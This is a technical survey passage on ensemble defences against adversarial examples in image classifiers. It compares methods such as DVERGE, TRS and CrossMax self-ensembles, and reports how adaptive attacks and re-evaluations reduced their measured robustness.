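GAL, DVERGE and TRS protect well against transfer attacks but much less against white-box ones. At a perturbation size of 0.02, each is about 60 percentage points more accurate under transfer attack than under white-box attack, compared with 16 points for the adversarially trained ensemble. At 0.03, just under the usual 8/255, Yang and colleagues measured DVERGE's accuracy as 51.0% under transfer attack and 2.2% under white-box attack, compared with 73.2% and 48.2% for adversarial training. The diverse ensembles' main advantage is on clean images, where DVERGE is almost 15 points more accurate than adversarial training.

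### ADP: disagreement about the wrong classes

*Improving Adversarial Robustness via Promoting Ensemble Diversity* introduced adaptive diversity promoting (ADP), which lets every member of the ensemble favour the correct class and diversifies only the probabilities of the other classes. Older work encouraged members to make different mistakes, but modern networks make few mistakes on their training images, and forcing them to make more would lower accuracy.

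For each training image, the program removes the correct class from each member's output and rescales the remaining probabilities to a vector of length one. These vectors form the columns of a matrix $M$. Diversity is the determinant of $M^\top M$, the squared volume that the vectors span. It is 1 if they are all perpendicular and 0 if any two coincide. The training loss for $K$ members is

$$\sum_{k=1}^{K} L_k \;-\; \alpha\, H(\bar p) \;-\; \beta \log \det(M^\top M)$$

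where $L_k$ is the usual loss of member $k$, and $H(\bar p)$ is the entropy of the averaged prediction, which is higher when the probability is more spread out. The diversity term does nothing without the entropy term. Ordinary training pushes the wrong classes' probabilities towards zero, and the diversity term affects only their proportions.

According to the paper's formulas, ideal training with three members, ten classes and $\alpha = 2$ (the value used in the experiments) would make each member give the correct class a probability of about 0.59. Each member would divide the other 0.41 equally among three of the nine wrong classes, with no overlap between members. For a picture of a horse, one member might give 0.14 each to deer, dog and cat, and another the same to bird, frog and ship. No wrong class then averages more than 0.05 across the ensemble, and when an attack starts pushing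 the first member towards "deer", the other members give that class no probability.

In its designers' tests, ADP reduced the ensemble's clean error on CIFAR-10 from 6.78% to 6.56%, although each member's error rose by about one point. It also raised accuracy under a white-box PGD attack with a budget of 0.01 from 23.4% to 48.4%. But that attack took only ten steps, each a tenth of the budget, which left almost no room for corrections. With 50 steps and five random starts, Yang and colleagues measured 9.3% accuracy, and in the *TRS* tests 1,000 steps reduced it to 2.9%. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues had also broken ADP with a stronger attack.

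ADP's designers tested transfer only between ensemble members, and found that ADP reduced it. ADP has almost no effect against attacks transferred from outside surrogates at a perturbation budget of 0.02. An eight-member ADP ensemble had 4.9% accuracy under white-box attack at that budget and 0.4% under transfer attack. Yang and colleagues interpret the lower accuracy under transfer attack as a possible sign that ADP masks gradients.

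### GAL: gradients that point in different directions

Kariyappa and Qureshi penalise similar gradients directly. Their gradient alignment loss (GAL) enters the training objective as

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} L_i \;+\; \lambda \log \sum_{a<b} \exp\big(\cos(g_a, g_b)\big)$$

where $g_a$ is the gradient of member $a$'s loss with respect to the image. They want to lower the largest cosine between any two members, but a maximum changes abruptly when a different pair becomes the largest. The logarithm of a sum of exponentials is a smooth substitute that still gives the most weight to the most similar pair. There is a limit to how far the members can diverge. Five gradients cannot all have pairwise cosines below −0.25, because the squared length of their sum would then be negative.

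The method needed a different activation function in the networks. The common ReLU activation outputs zero for negative inputs, which leaves many zeros in the image gradient, and the training signal cannot pass through them. Kariyappa and Qureshi used a "leaky" version that keeps a small slope for negative inputs. They also trained on images with random noise so that the networks' gradients would differ both at each image and around it.

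They attacked ensembles of five GAL members using five similar outside networks, just as they had attacked their ordinary ensembles. For comparison, they tested Ensemble Adversarial Training with one fixed network as the source. The table gives the accuracy of ResNet-20 ensembles under the most damaging of five attacks.

| Training | Clean | Transfer, 0.03 | Transfer, 0.09 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 88.9% | 8.6% | 3.2% |
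| GAL | 84.0% | 50.0% | 11.7% |
| Ensemble Adversarial Training | 87.9% | 65.9% | 30.5% |
| Both | 84.7% | 71.3% | 46.3% |

GAL raised accuracy at a perturbation budget of 0.03 by more than 40 points, but the older method, training on transferred examples, raised it by 16 points more and lost only one point of clean accuracy. Adding GAL to the older method gained another five points at 0.03 and 16 at 0.09, but lowered clean accuracy by three points. Diverse gradients can therefore help a defender who already trains on transferred examples, mainly at large budgets.

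An ensemble of two ResNets and three simpler convolutional networks kept only 10.6% accuracy at 0.03 when trained without GAL, so varying the architecture did almost nothing. With GAL, it kept 42.4%.

Kariyappa and Qureshi reported no white-box accuracy for GAL, but Yang and colleagues later measured 8.3% to 9.3% for three-member ensembles at a perturbation size of 0.01. They also found that more than 80% of adversarial examples transferred between two of the three members at 0.03. GAL's accuracy against attacks from outside surrogates at 0.03 fell from 39.8% to 21.7% as the ensemble grew from three to eight members, while its clean accuracy rose from 88.3% to 92.4%. The penalty may have constrained the larger ensembles less.

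### DVERGE: training each member on the others' weaknesses

DVERGE builds on the explanation that attacks transfer between networks because the networks use the same features. Adversarial training discourages a network from using features that a small change to the input can reverse, which lowers clean accuracy. DVERGE lets ensemble members use these features but trains different members to use different ones.

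Take a photograph of a dog and another of a ship. The training procedure is:

1. Change the dog photograph, within a budget, until a chosen layer of member 1 responds to it much as it does to the ship. A person still sees a dog, but member 1 is likely to answer "ship". The changes contain the features by which member 1 recognises ships.
2. Make a version of the dog photograph for every other member in the same way.
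3. Train each member to answer "dog" on the versions made from the other members.
4. Repeat with new pairs of photographs, and pick a different layer at random for each pass through the data.

In symbols, $x$ is the ship, $x_s$ the dog with label $y_s$, and $f_j^l$ the response of layer $l$ in member $j$. The altered image and the loss for member $i$ are

$$x'_j = \arg\min_{\|z - x_s\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} \big\| f_j^l(z) - f_j^l(x) \big\|_2^2, \qquad \text{loss}_i = \sum_{j \ne i} L\big(f_i(x'_j),\, y_s\big)$$

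This resembles Ensemble Adversarial Training, except that the attacks come from the other members, which also change during training. No member trains on images made from itself, so the loss does not directly train it to resist white-box attacks.

At a perturbation budget of 0.03, only 3% to 6% of the examples that fooled one DVERGE member also fooled another, compared with 60% to 70% for ADP. A white-box attack on the whole ensemble at the same budget still reduced accuracy to 2.2%. An example crafted on one member exploits that member's weaknesses and rarely works on the others, but an attacker with access to all three can search for a change that lowers the average probability they give the correct class.

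The budget $\varepsilon$ used to make the training images controls a trade-off. The table is for ensembles of five.

| Training budget | Clean | Transfer, 0.03 | White-box, 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 92.3% | 30.5% | 43.1% |
| 0.05 | 91.5% | 57.2% | 48.9% |
| 0.07 | 90.2% | 66.5% | 42.3% |

A larger training budget more than doubled accuracy under transfer attack and lowered clean accuracy by two points. Ensembles of three and eight members followed the same pattern. White-box accuracy, however, rose and then fell as the budget grew. In the ensemble of five trained at 0.07, 79% of the examples crafted on the second member fooled the fourth, and 48% of those crafted on the fourth fooled the second. Yang and colleagues suspect that such pairs explain the fall.

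Despite the vulnerable pair, the ensemble had the highest accuracy of the three under transfer attack from outside surrogates. In a second experiment, fewer examples transferred between members when the procedure always used a late layer of the network than when it used an early one, but accuracy against outside surrogates was also lower, at 32.8% compared with 50.7%. The early layer had made each member more robust by itself, which evidently mattered more than keeping the members' weaknesses distinct.

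Adding members helped DVERGE but not GAL. With the perturbation budget in training fixed at 0.05, DVERGE's accuracy under transfer attacks with a budget of 0.03 was 26.6% for three members, 57.2% for five and 63.6% for eight. In the linear toy model, extra members don't improve robustness to attacks from an outside surrogate. But each member of a larger DVERGE ensemble also trains against more models, which changes the members themselves.

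All these transfer figures come from undefended surrogates, which produce weak attacks on defended models. Yang and colleagues repeated the test with surrogate ensembles trained by the same method as the target. At a perturbation size of 0.03, accuracy fell from 51.0% to 23.8% for a three-member DVERGE ensemble, from 65.0% to 32.0% for an eight-member one, and from 39.8% to 13.8% for GAL. An attacker who knows the training method and can repeat it therefore reduces accuracy under transfer attack by at least half.

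In a five-member ensemble, adding DVERGE to adversarial training raised clean accuracy from 78.6% to 83.4% and accuracy under transfer attacks at 0.03 from 73.8% to 76.6%, but lowered white-box accuracy at 0.03 from 48.5% to 42.2%. Yang and colleagues attribute the drop to limited capacity, since a small network that learns more of the fragile features can learn fewer robust ones.

### TRS: perpendicular gradients and smooth members

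TRS puts its theory into practice with a penalty for each pair of members $F$ and $G$, which has one term for similar gradients and one for a lack of smoothness:

$$\lambda_a \big|\cos(g_F, g_G)\big| \;+\; \lambda_b \max_{\|\hat x - x\|_\infty \le \delta} \Big( \|\nabla \ell_F(\hat x)\|_2 + \|\nabla \ell_G(\hat x)\|_2 \Big)$$

The first term uses the absolute value of the cosine, so it favours perpendicular gradients. GAL would reward opposite gradients, but with those, any small change that helps one member harms the other. The second term flattens the two members' losses at the point near each training image where they are steepest. Six steps of PGD are used to find this point. Adversarial training runs a similar search for the point where the loss is highest.

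The full method, which searches the neighbourhood of each training image, had 50.5% accuracy under white-box PGD at 0.01, compared with 15.7% when the penalty applied only to the gradient at the image itself.

*TRS* also reports what happens when either term is missing. The table gives white-box accuracy under 50-step PGD.

| Penalty | CIFAR-10, 0.02 | MNIST, 0.15 |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity only | 0% | 0% |
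| Smoothness only | 13.8% | 80.7% |
| Both | 15.1% | 85.1% |

Most of the gain in robustness comes from smoothness, which a single network can also have. The similarity term raises accuracy by 1.3 points on CIFAR-10 and 4.4 on MNIST. It helped more under another white-box attack, Carlini and Wagner's, where it raised accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 43.0% to 58.1%. These are all white-box results, so they don't show how much the similarity term helps against transfer attacks.

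TRS outperforms DVERGE most at large perturbation budgets. Under transfer attacks with a budget of 0.06 on CIFAR-10, TRS kept 35.8% accuracy and DVERGE kept 4.0%. On MNIST at 0.4, the figures were 86.4% and 20.2%. TRS also did better on CIFAR-100 under white-box PGD at 0.01, with 23.0% accuracy against DVERGE's 11.3%. In exchange, TRS is about five percentage points less accurate than DVERGE on clean CIFAR-10 images.

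Adding TRS to adversarial training improves robustness only slightly at the perturbation budgets used in training. On CIFAR-10, it raised accuracy from 76.1% to 76.6% under white-box PGD at 0.02, and from 93.9% to 94.9% under transfer attack at 0.03, counting only images that the ensemble classified correctly before the attack. The exception was MNIST at perturbations larger than the training budget of 0.2. Under transfer attack at 0.4, adding TRS raised accuracy from 8.1% to 98.5%.

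### Smoother members share more of their failures

Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny, Sundaram and Chandrasekaran (2024), in *LOTOS*, found that making ensemble members smoother can also make attacks transfer more easily between them. They limited each network's Lipschitz constant $L$, the most its output can change per unit of change in its input, by capping how much each layer can stretch its input. With three ResNet-18s on CIFAR-10, lower caps made each network more robust, but a larger share of adversarial examples transferred between them.

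Their explanation is that tightly constrained networks have fewer ways to fit the data and so end up more alike. They also prove that, on examples crafted on $F$ within a budget $\varepsilon$, the average losses of $F$ and $G$ differ by at most

$$2L\varepsilon + \big|\text{difference between their average losses on clean images}\big|$$

A smaller $L$ therefore forces the two losses closer together. It also limits how far either loss can rise, and both networks may keep answering correctly, so the theorem doesn't prove that they fail together, and the measurements are better evidence.

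A higher transfer rate does not necessarily make an ensemble less robust, because the rate here counts only images on which the attack has already fooled the first network. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an attack fools one member on 80% of images and that half of those examples also fool a second member. Both then fail on 40% of images. If smoothing cuts the first figure to 40% and raises the share that transfers to 75%, both fail on only 30%. The images that still fool a robust network may also be the hardest ones, which would raise the transfer rate even if the networks had not become more alike.

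Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues propose a remedy, also called LOTOS, that makes corresponding layers of different members sensitive to different directions. Let $A$ and $B$ be the matrices that represent the same layer in two members, and let $v_i$ and $v'_i$ be the input directions that $A$ and $B$ stretch most. The penalty for that layer is

$$\sum_{i=1}^{k} w_i \Big( \max(0, \|A v'_i\| - m) + \max(0, \|B v_i\| - m) \Big)$$

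where $m$ is the amount of stretching the method tolerates and the weights $w_i$ emphasise the strongest directions. If $A$ responds strongly to a change, $B$ should hardly respond to it. For convolutional layers, a small $k$ is enough, so the extra computation is slight. LOTOS raised the accuracy of ResNet-18 ensembles under black-box attack on CIFAR-10 by six percentage points, and by 10.7 points when added to an earlier ensemble method.

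### CEAR: ensembles with a guarantee

The results so far are only upper bounds on robustness. Sadig, Maleki and colleagues (2026), in *CEAR*, measure a lower bound instead, using randomised smoothing. A smoothed classifier adds random noise to many copies of an image, classifies each copy and returns the most common answer. If the noise has standard deviation $\sigma$ and the winning class has a probability of at least $p$, no change with an $\ell_2$ length below

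$$R = \sigma\, \Phi^{-1}(p)$$

can alter the answer, where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. With $\sigma = 0.25$ and $p = 0.98$, for instance, $R$ is 0.51. Certified accuracy at a given radius is the share of images that the classifier gets right with a guarantee at least that large. The guarantee covers white-box and black-box attackers alike.

CEAR smooths an ensemble of five networks. Each member trains with a different amount of noise, which is the main source of diversity, and learns from the softened probabilities of its own teacher network. CEAR combines the members' predictions using either a weighted average, which gives more weight to members with higher certified accuracy, or the geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all the predictions. The table gives certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 with $\sigma = 0.25$. Both CEAR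 rows use the weighted average. SWEEN is an earlier smoothed ensemble.

| Classifier | Radius 0 | Radius 0.25 | Radius 0.5 | Radius 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One smoothed network | 76% | 59% | 37% | 22% |
| SWEEN | 77% | 61% | 46% | 30% |
| CEAR, same noise for all | 79% | 65% | 47% | 31% |
| CEAR, varied noise | 76% | 63% | 49% | 36% |

Most of the gain at radius 0.5 comes from using several networks rather than one. Varying the noise raises certified accuracy by two points there and five at 0.75, but lowers it by three at radius 0. With the geometric median, varied noise lowered certified accuracy at 0.5 from 51% to 45%. These radii are also small. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, an $\ell_2$ radius of 0.5 covers all per-pixel changes of up to 2.3/255, but not all changes of up to 8/255.

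Sadig and colleagues also crafted attacks on one member at a time and counted how often they succeeded across the ensemble. At 0.03, the success rate was 46.0% for CEAR and 60.1% for SWEEN. The single network's 96.6% isn't comparable, because the attacker had access to the network being tested. CEAR also adds noise to its inputs to obscure gradients, and the test omitted Square Attack, the part of AutoAttack that doesn't use gradients. This weakness doesn't affect the certified figures.

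Each CEAR member also has its own training set, but Sadig and colleagues did not measure what this contributes. Different data alone is unlikely to prevent transfer, since Szegedy and colleagues found that large enough adversarial changes transferred even between networks trained on separate halves of MNIST.

### Diverse ensembles against one robust network

In their work on PubDef, Sitawarin and colleagues tested two ensembles, DVERGE and TRS, against attacks from public models. Both were combined with adversarial training, but neither did better than a single adversarially trained network. Under the worst attack on CIFAR-10, DVERGE kept 59.6% accuracy and TRS kept 66.7%, while the best adversarially trained single network of its architecture kept 68.8%.

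On CIFAR-100, TRS scored 39.1% and the single robust network scored 32.8%. But that network was probably one of the attacker's surrogates, while TRS was not, so the lead may not reflect a better method.

The single network in these comparisons was the best of its architecture on a public leaderboard, so it had beaten many other training recipes, whereas each ensemble represents one method. The comparisons also do not match computing time, since an ensemble has to run all its members for every answer. On 10,000 CIFAR-10 images, one smoothed network took 33 seconds and CEAR took 162 to 171.

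Training times vary even more. Yang and colleagues timed 200 passes through CIFAR-10 for three ResNet-20s on one GPU. The table lists those times with accuracy at a perturbation size of 0.03 from the same study.

| Training | Hours | Clean | Transfer, 0.03 | White-box, 0.03 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1.0 | 93.9% | 0% | 0% |
| ADP | 2.0 | 92.8% | 0% | 0% |
| GAL | 7.5 | 88.3% | 39.8% | 0% |
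| DVERGE | 10.5 | 91.3% | 51.0% | 2.2% |
| Adversarial training | 11.5 | 77.2% | 73.2% | 48.2% |

Adversarial training takes nearly the same time as DVERGE and protects much better against both kinds of attacker at this budget. DVERGE does better against transfer attacks at a budget of 0.01, with 83.2% accuracy compared with 76.3%, because the adversarially trained ensemble starts from a lower clean accuracy. TRS is the slowest of the four diversity methods to train. In the *TRS* timings, which used a different GPU, it took 3.7 times as long per pass as DVERGE. Applied to the DVERGE time in the table, that ratio would give about 39 hours, more than three times as long as adversarial training.

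The adversarially trained ensemble has low clean accuracy partly because its networks are small. Yang and colleagues note that adversarial training needs much larger ones. In Sitawarin and colleagues' CIFAR-10 test, the single wide ResNet was eight points more accurate on clean images than the three adversarially trained ResNet-20s. The top single network on RobustBench is more accurate on clean images than any GAL, DVERGE or TRS ensemble in these tests, and it keeps most of that accuracy under white-box attack at 8/255.

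Adding small members is a poor substitute for this. When Yang and colleagues enlarged their adversarially trained ensemble from three members to eight, white-box accuracy at 0.03 rose from 48.2% to 48.9%, accuracy under transfer rose from 73.2% to 74.9%, and clean accuracy rose by two points. The larger ensemble needs 2.7 times the computation per answer. A fair test would compare the ensemble with one larger network that uses the same total computation for training and running, but the DVERGE and TRS experiments compare ensembles of ResNet-20s only with one another.

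## Do ensemble defences hold when the attack is designed for them?

Ensemble defences usually fail against attacks designed for them. Researchers have repeatedly built attacks around the way an ensemble combines its members, and removed most of the apparent robustness it had shown against standard attacks. Some of the original scores were high because of masked gradients, and others because the attack stopped too early. In most cases, though, one altered image could also fool most of the members at once. The gains that have survived are a few percentage points, and the best-documented ones come from ensembles of adversarially trained networks.

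### Combining weak defences

In *Adversarial Example Defenses*, He, Wei and colleagues (2017) ran an early test of whether several weak defences add up to a strong one. They gave the attacker full knowledge of each combination and measured the average $\ell_2$ length of the changes the attack needed, with pixel values from 0 to 1.

Their first case was feature squeezing, which runs a classifier on the original image, on a copy with fewer colours and on a smoothed copy. It rejects the image if the three outputs differ too much. Reducing the colours should remove small changes to many pixels, and smoothing should remove large changes to a few, but the attack succeeded on every image.

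| Dataset | No defence | Fewer colours | Smoothing | Combined detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1.38 | 3.86 | 1.57 | 4.76 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.214 | 0.945 | 0.205 | 0.601 |

On MNIST, fooling the combined detector took a 23% larger change to the image than fooling colour reduction alone, but on CIFAR-10 it took a smaller change. Combining the two methods can hardly have helped the attacker, because an image that passes the combined check must also fool the classifier on the reduced-colour copy, or come close. More likely, the attack on colour reduction alone missed smaller changes that would have worked. Rounding the colours removes the gradient, so the attack had to optimise without that step and then check whether the result still worked after rounding.

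The second case was an ensemble of one general digit classifier and 20 specialists, each trained on some of the ten digits. He and colleagues made the general classifier and every relevant specialist agree on the same wrong digit, with an average change of 2.50. That is 81% more than an undefended network needed. However, this attack had to produce a chosen wrong digit, while the undefended figure appears to come from untargeted attacks, which are easier because any wrong digit counts.

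The third case combined three adversarial-example detectors designed by different teams. Gong's is a network trained to tell attacked images from clean ones. Metzen's does the same using the classifier's inner layers, and Feinman's looks for unusual values in the last hidden layer. The system rejected an image if any detector flagged it. On CIFAR-10, the attack needed a change of 0.11 without detectors and 0.18 with all three, only slightly more than the strongest detector required alone. The table shows how often examples crafted against one detector also fooled the others.

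| Crafted against | Fooled Gong | Fooled Metzen | Fooled Feinman |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gong | 100% | 43% | 96% |
| Metzen | 51% | 100% | 92% |
| Feinman | 21% | 18% | 100% |

He et al. attribute the combination's weakness to this transfer. That fits Feinman's detector, which adds almost nothing to the other two. But Gong's and Metzen's detectors look more complementary, since only about half of the examples transferred between them, and an attack on all three at once still succeeded with little distortion. An attacker who targets the whole combination doesn't have to rely on transfer.

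### Diversity training and error-correcting codes

In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr and colleagues re-tested three ensembles. One was ADP, which trains its members to disagree about the wrong classes. Its designers had reported 48.4% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a perturbation budget of 0.01. At 0.02, ADP had even appeared more robust than an adversarially trained network (30.4% compared with 27.8%), which was suspicious for a method that never trains on adversarial examples. Nothing in ADP's training objective seemed likely to mask gradients, so Tramèr and colleagues suspected that the original ten-step attack had simply not finished. They strengthened it a little at a time:

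| Attack on ADP | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Original test, ten steps | 48.4% |
| Steps three times as large | 26% |
| 50 steps | 20% |
| 250 steps | 10% |
| 250 steps, three attempts per image | 7% |
| Brendel and Bethge's attack added | 5% |
| That attack repeated on the remaining images | 0% |

Brendel and Bethge's attack works in the opposite direction from PGD. It starts from a heavily altered image that the model already misclassifies, then moves along the decision boundary towards the original.

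The second ensemble used error-correcting codes, which add redundancy to a message so that the receiver can recover it despite some errors. Each class has a codeword, a string of zeros and ones, and each member learns to predict one digit of it. One member might separate horses, ships and frogs from everything else, and another might separate horses, trucks and cats. The ensemble picks the class whose codeword is closest to the members' outputs. Because each member learns a different task, the designers hoped that adversarial examples would not transfer between them.

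The designers reported 57% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a perturbation budget of 0.031 (about 8/255) and almost 40% at 0.5, where no classifier can beat guessing. They took the drop in accuracy as evidence against gradient masking, but a competent attack would have reduced accuracy much further.

The cause was severe numerical instability in how the code computed the loss. It squashed each member's output into the range from 0 to 1, took a logarithm, converted the result to probabilities and took another logarithm. Tramèr and colleagues removed the squashing and the first logarithm and used a loss based on the margin between class scores, which brought accuracy below 20%. Aiming the attack at each of the nine wrong classes in turn, with five random starts for each, brought it below 5%.

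The third ensemble, EMPIR, takes a majority vote among one ordinary network and two that store their numbers at very low precision. Tramèr and colleagues ran 100 steps of PGD on the average of the members' probabilities. This reduced accuracy to 1.5% at 0.031, even though the average is not the ideal objective against a vote. A three-way vote normally fails only if at least two members fail, so on almost every image the same change fooled at least two of the three networks.

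### Ensemble everything everywhere

A more ambitious defence came from Fort and Lakshminarayanan (2024), in *Ensemble everything everywhere*. It builds most of its ensemble out of a single network, in three stages:

1. Shrink the image from 32 pixels across to 16, 8 and 4, and enlarge each version again. Add random noise, small shifts and changes of contrast and colour, then feed all four versions to the network together.
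2. Attach a simple linear classifier to each of many intermediate layers, so that every layer makes its own prediction.
3. Combine the predictions with a rule called CrossMax.

The second stage rests on Fort and Lakshminarayanan's experiment with a 152-layer ResNet. When they attacked the network's final answer, most intermediate layers still classified the original object correctly. Attacks on early or middle layers also mainly affected layers in the same part of the network. They concluded that an attacker would have to fool layers with largely separate weaknesses.

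CrossMax is meant to stop one confidently wrong layer from deciding the answer. Let $z_{ic}$ be the score that predictor $i$ gives to class $c$. The rule computes

$$\hat z_{ic} = z_{ic} - \max_{c'} z_{ic'}, \qquad \tilde z_{ic} = \hat z_{ic} - \max_{i'} \hat z_{i'c}$$

and then gives each class its third-highest value of $\tilde z_{ic}$ across the layers. For an ensemble of equally good networks, it uses the median instead.

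Suppose three networks score "horse" and "deer" as (2, 0), (2, 0) and (0, 10), and an attacker has fooled the third. Averaging gives "deer", by 3.3 to 1.3. CrossMax first subtracts each network's highest score from both of its scores, which gives (0, −2), (0, −2) and (−10, 0). It then subtracts the highest value for each class across the networks, which changes nothing here because both are already zero. The medians are 0 for "horse" and −2 for "deer", so the ensemble answers "horse".

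Fort and Lakshminarayanan tested the defence at 8/255 with the version of AutoAttack for randomised models. On CIFAR-10, the multi-resolution network alone kept 41% accuracy. Combining its layers raised this to 53%, and combining three such self-ensembles raised it to 72%. The full combination scored 48% on CIFAR-100, about five points above the best model on RobustBench. None of these models had adversarial training, and adding a light form of it raised the full combination's accuracy to 78% on CIFAR-10 and 51% on CIFAR-100.

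The CIFAR-10 tests used only 128 images, so the 72% has a standard error of about four points. Another result should also have raised doubts. When Fort and Lakshminarayanan applied CrossMax to three late checkpoints from a single training run, without the intermediate layers, accuracy rose from 41% to 68%. Checkpoints this close together are almost the same network and should have almost the same weaknesses, so the gain more likely came from CrossMax obstructing the attack.

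They argued that their model wasn't masking its gradients, because attacks on it produced changes that people could recognise as features of the target class, as attacks on adversarially trained models often do. If the gradients were useless, we would expect the changes to look like noise.

### The re-evaluation

The defence did much worse against attacks that Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024) designed for it in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*. They trained it with the published code, which does not include the larger combination behind the 72% figure. The table gives accuracy on 100 test images at 8/255, averaged over ten runs.

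| Attack | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | 64.1% |
| AutoAttack | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| PGD on the defence itself, 500 steps | 54.0% | 34.6% |
| PGD on a copy with plain averaging, then transferred | 32.6% | 22.2% |
| The same, averaging gradients over the randomness | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| The same, with more steps, more averaging and a different loss | 11.3% | 13.8% |
| Best of this and a second adaptive attack | 10.9% | 13.6% |

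Zhang and colleagues made a copy of the defence that replaced the CrossMax rule with a plain average of the layers' scores, attacked that copy, and gave the resulting images to the real defence. This step cut accuracy by a further 21 points on CIFAR-10, more than any other step, and by 12 points on CIFAR-100. It is a transfer attack in form, but the attacker has every parameter and uses the copy only to get better gradients.

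CrossMax interferes with gradients because each class score depends mainly on whichever layer currently ranks third. The gradient therefore carries almost no information about the other layers, and it changes abruptly when the ranking changes. Fort and Lakshminarayanan had presented these changes as an advantage because the attacker has to keep adjusting to them. The changes stopped the gradient attack, but images that fool most layers at once still existed.

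Randomness caused the rest of the masking. Zhang and colleagues plotted the loss around an image and found sharp spikes all over the surface. Fixing the random noise made the surface much smoother, and averaging over many draws of the noise partly smoothed it. Their results improved as they averaged more gradients per step, up to about 100.

They also tested the original evaluation's attack with a check that Roland Zimmermann and colleagues had devised. The check replaces the model's last layer with one trained so that every image has an adversarial example nearby. A sound attack should always find one, but this attack succeeded only 60% of the time.

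As for the recognisable changes, Zhang and colleagues reply that interpretable gradients are common in robust models but don't guarantee robustness. An earlier defence, ME-Net, also combined interpretable changes with low robustness.

The layers had seemed to fail separately because each test attacked only one of them, as had happened with DVERGE's members.

### A bug in the first re-evaluation

The first version of the re-evaluation wrongly reported accuracy near zero. Fort (2025), in *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles*, traced the error to an attack that ran in up to 20 rounds. Each round limited its changes to 8/255, but measured them from the previous round's output instead of the original image. When Fort reran the code, the total change after each of the first four rounds was 8/255, 15.8/255, 23.6/255 and 30.5/255. After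 20 rounds it could reach 160/255, which is more than enough to turn any image grey.

Zhang and Tramèr acknowledged the mistake within days of Fort's discovery in December 2024. The corrected report, which is the source of the figures in the table, merged their work with a separate evaluation by Schlarmann, Croce and Hein. Zhang and colleagues now save the altered images to disk, and a second program tests them against the original photographs and defence.

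Fort maintains that the defence has some real robustness. He measured more than 20% accuracy on CIFAR-100 when a stronger version, which uses all 54 layers where a prediction is available, faced an attack that keeps to the budget. He calls this figure preliminary. Even if it holds, it is about half the best RobustBench score on that dataset.

He also argues that some successful attacks change what people see. At a lecture, he showed the audience altered pictures of a house and the sea and asked them to choose from a short list of classes. They chose "road" and "mountain", as the model had. Two pictures are little evidence, and Zhang and colleagues found that only some of their adversarial examples looked like the target class. Bartoldson and colleagues estimated that one in ten attacked CIFAR-10 images no longer fits its label, but even that rate could not explain a fall in accuracy from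 89% to 11%.

### Ensembles that pick a member at random

Some ensembles run only one member per input and choose it at random. This costs no more per answer than a single network, and the attacker doesn't know which member will respond. If the ensemble picks member $f_i$ with probability $\alpha_i$, an attacker who changes image $x$ by $\delta$ causes an error with probability

$$\sum_{i=1}^{M} \alpha_i \, \mathbb{1}\{f_i(x+\delta) \ne y\}$$

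where the indicator $\mathbb{1}$ is 1 if that member gets the image wrong and 0 otherwise. Robust accuracy is one minus the average, over images, of the highest value the attacker can reach.

This sum changes only in jumps, so attackers have usually run PGD on the members' average loss instead. Dbouk and Shanbhag (2022), in *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles*, showed that this attack can miss adversarial examples even when every member is linear. An example is an ensemble of two members from the linear toy model, with perpendicular gradients, the same margin $m$ and equal chances of selection. An attacker with a budget of $1.2m$ can move straight along one gradient and fool that member, so the ensemble is wrong half the time. PGD on the average loss moves between the two gradients, which lowers each member's margin by only $0.85m$ and fools neither. Accuracy measured with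 PGD is therefore 100%, although the first attack lowers it to 50%.

Their own attack, ARC, goes through the ensemble's members one at a time. For each member, it uses a linear approximation to find the nearest decision boundary, then changes the input just enough in that direction to cross it. It keeps the change only if the ensemble's expected accuracy does not rise.

A defence called BAT trains one network adversarially and a second on the first one's adversarial examples. With ResNet-20s on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, BAT scored 61.1% under PGD on the average loss but only 40.7% under ARC, while the first network alone scored 45.7%. Ten random restarts should strengthen PGD, but they left BAT's accuracy slightly higher, because the change to the image that most increases the average loss doesn't always fool the most networks.

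BAT uses its first member about 90% of the time. If the second member always failed under attack, the ensemble would score about 0.9 × 45.7%, or 41.1%. ARC's result is almost the same, so the second member contributed almost nothing, and always using the first would have scored higher.

Dbouk and Shanbhag also built a random ensemble from three published DVERGE networks. Each network correctly classified about 87% of the examples crafted on another, but none of those crafted on itself. The ensemble's accuracy at 8/255 was 43.4% under PGD on the average loss and 14.9% under ARC. If the attacker could have fooled only one member at a time, accuracy would have stayed near two-thirds. Under ARC, an altered image fooled more than two and a half of the three members on average.

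### Why AutoAttack can miss the problem

Boytsov, Joshi and Condessa (2024), in *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks*, built a random ensemble that scored very well under AutoAttack but gave almost no real protection. They placed a small denoising network, called a front end, before an ordinary classifier and trained only the front end, for at most one pass through the data at a tiny learning rate. The front end barely changed the images, but it made the gradients useless to an attacker. The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 for ResNet-18 networks.

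| Defence | PGD | Square Attack | PGD that bypasses the front end |
|---|---|---|---|
| One network | 0% | 1% | – |
| One network with a front end | 88% | 1% | 0% |
| Random choice of three networks | 2% | 76% | – |
| Random choice of three, with front ends | 89% | 74% | 3% |

The front end defeats PGD and the random choice of member defeats Square Attack, but neither makes the networks any harder to fool. Square Attack keeps a change only if the scores move in the attacker's favour, and here the scores also move when a different member is chosen.

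In the most extreme case, the defence picked at random among three classifiers with front ends and light adversarial training, at 2/255. It kept 90.8% accuracy under AutoAttack's gradient attacks and Square Attack combined, but examples crafted on the same classifiers without their front ends reduced accuracy to 18.2%. AutoAttack's gradient attacks had averaged over the random choice of classifier, but averaging can't correct gradients that are misleading in every classifier.

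When AutoAttack detects a randomised model, it prints a warning that recommends another version of the attack. That version leaves out Square Attack, and Boytsov and colleagues say the warning is easy to miss. RobustBench does not accept randomised models, but people can still run its attack on them.

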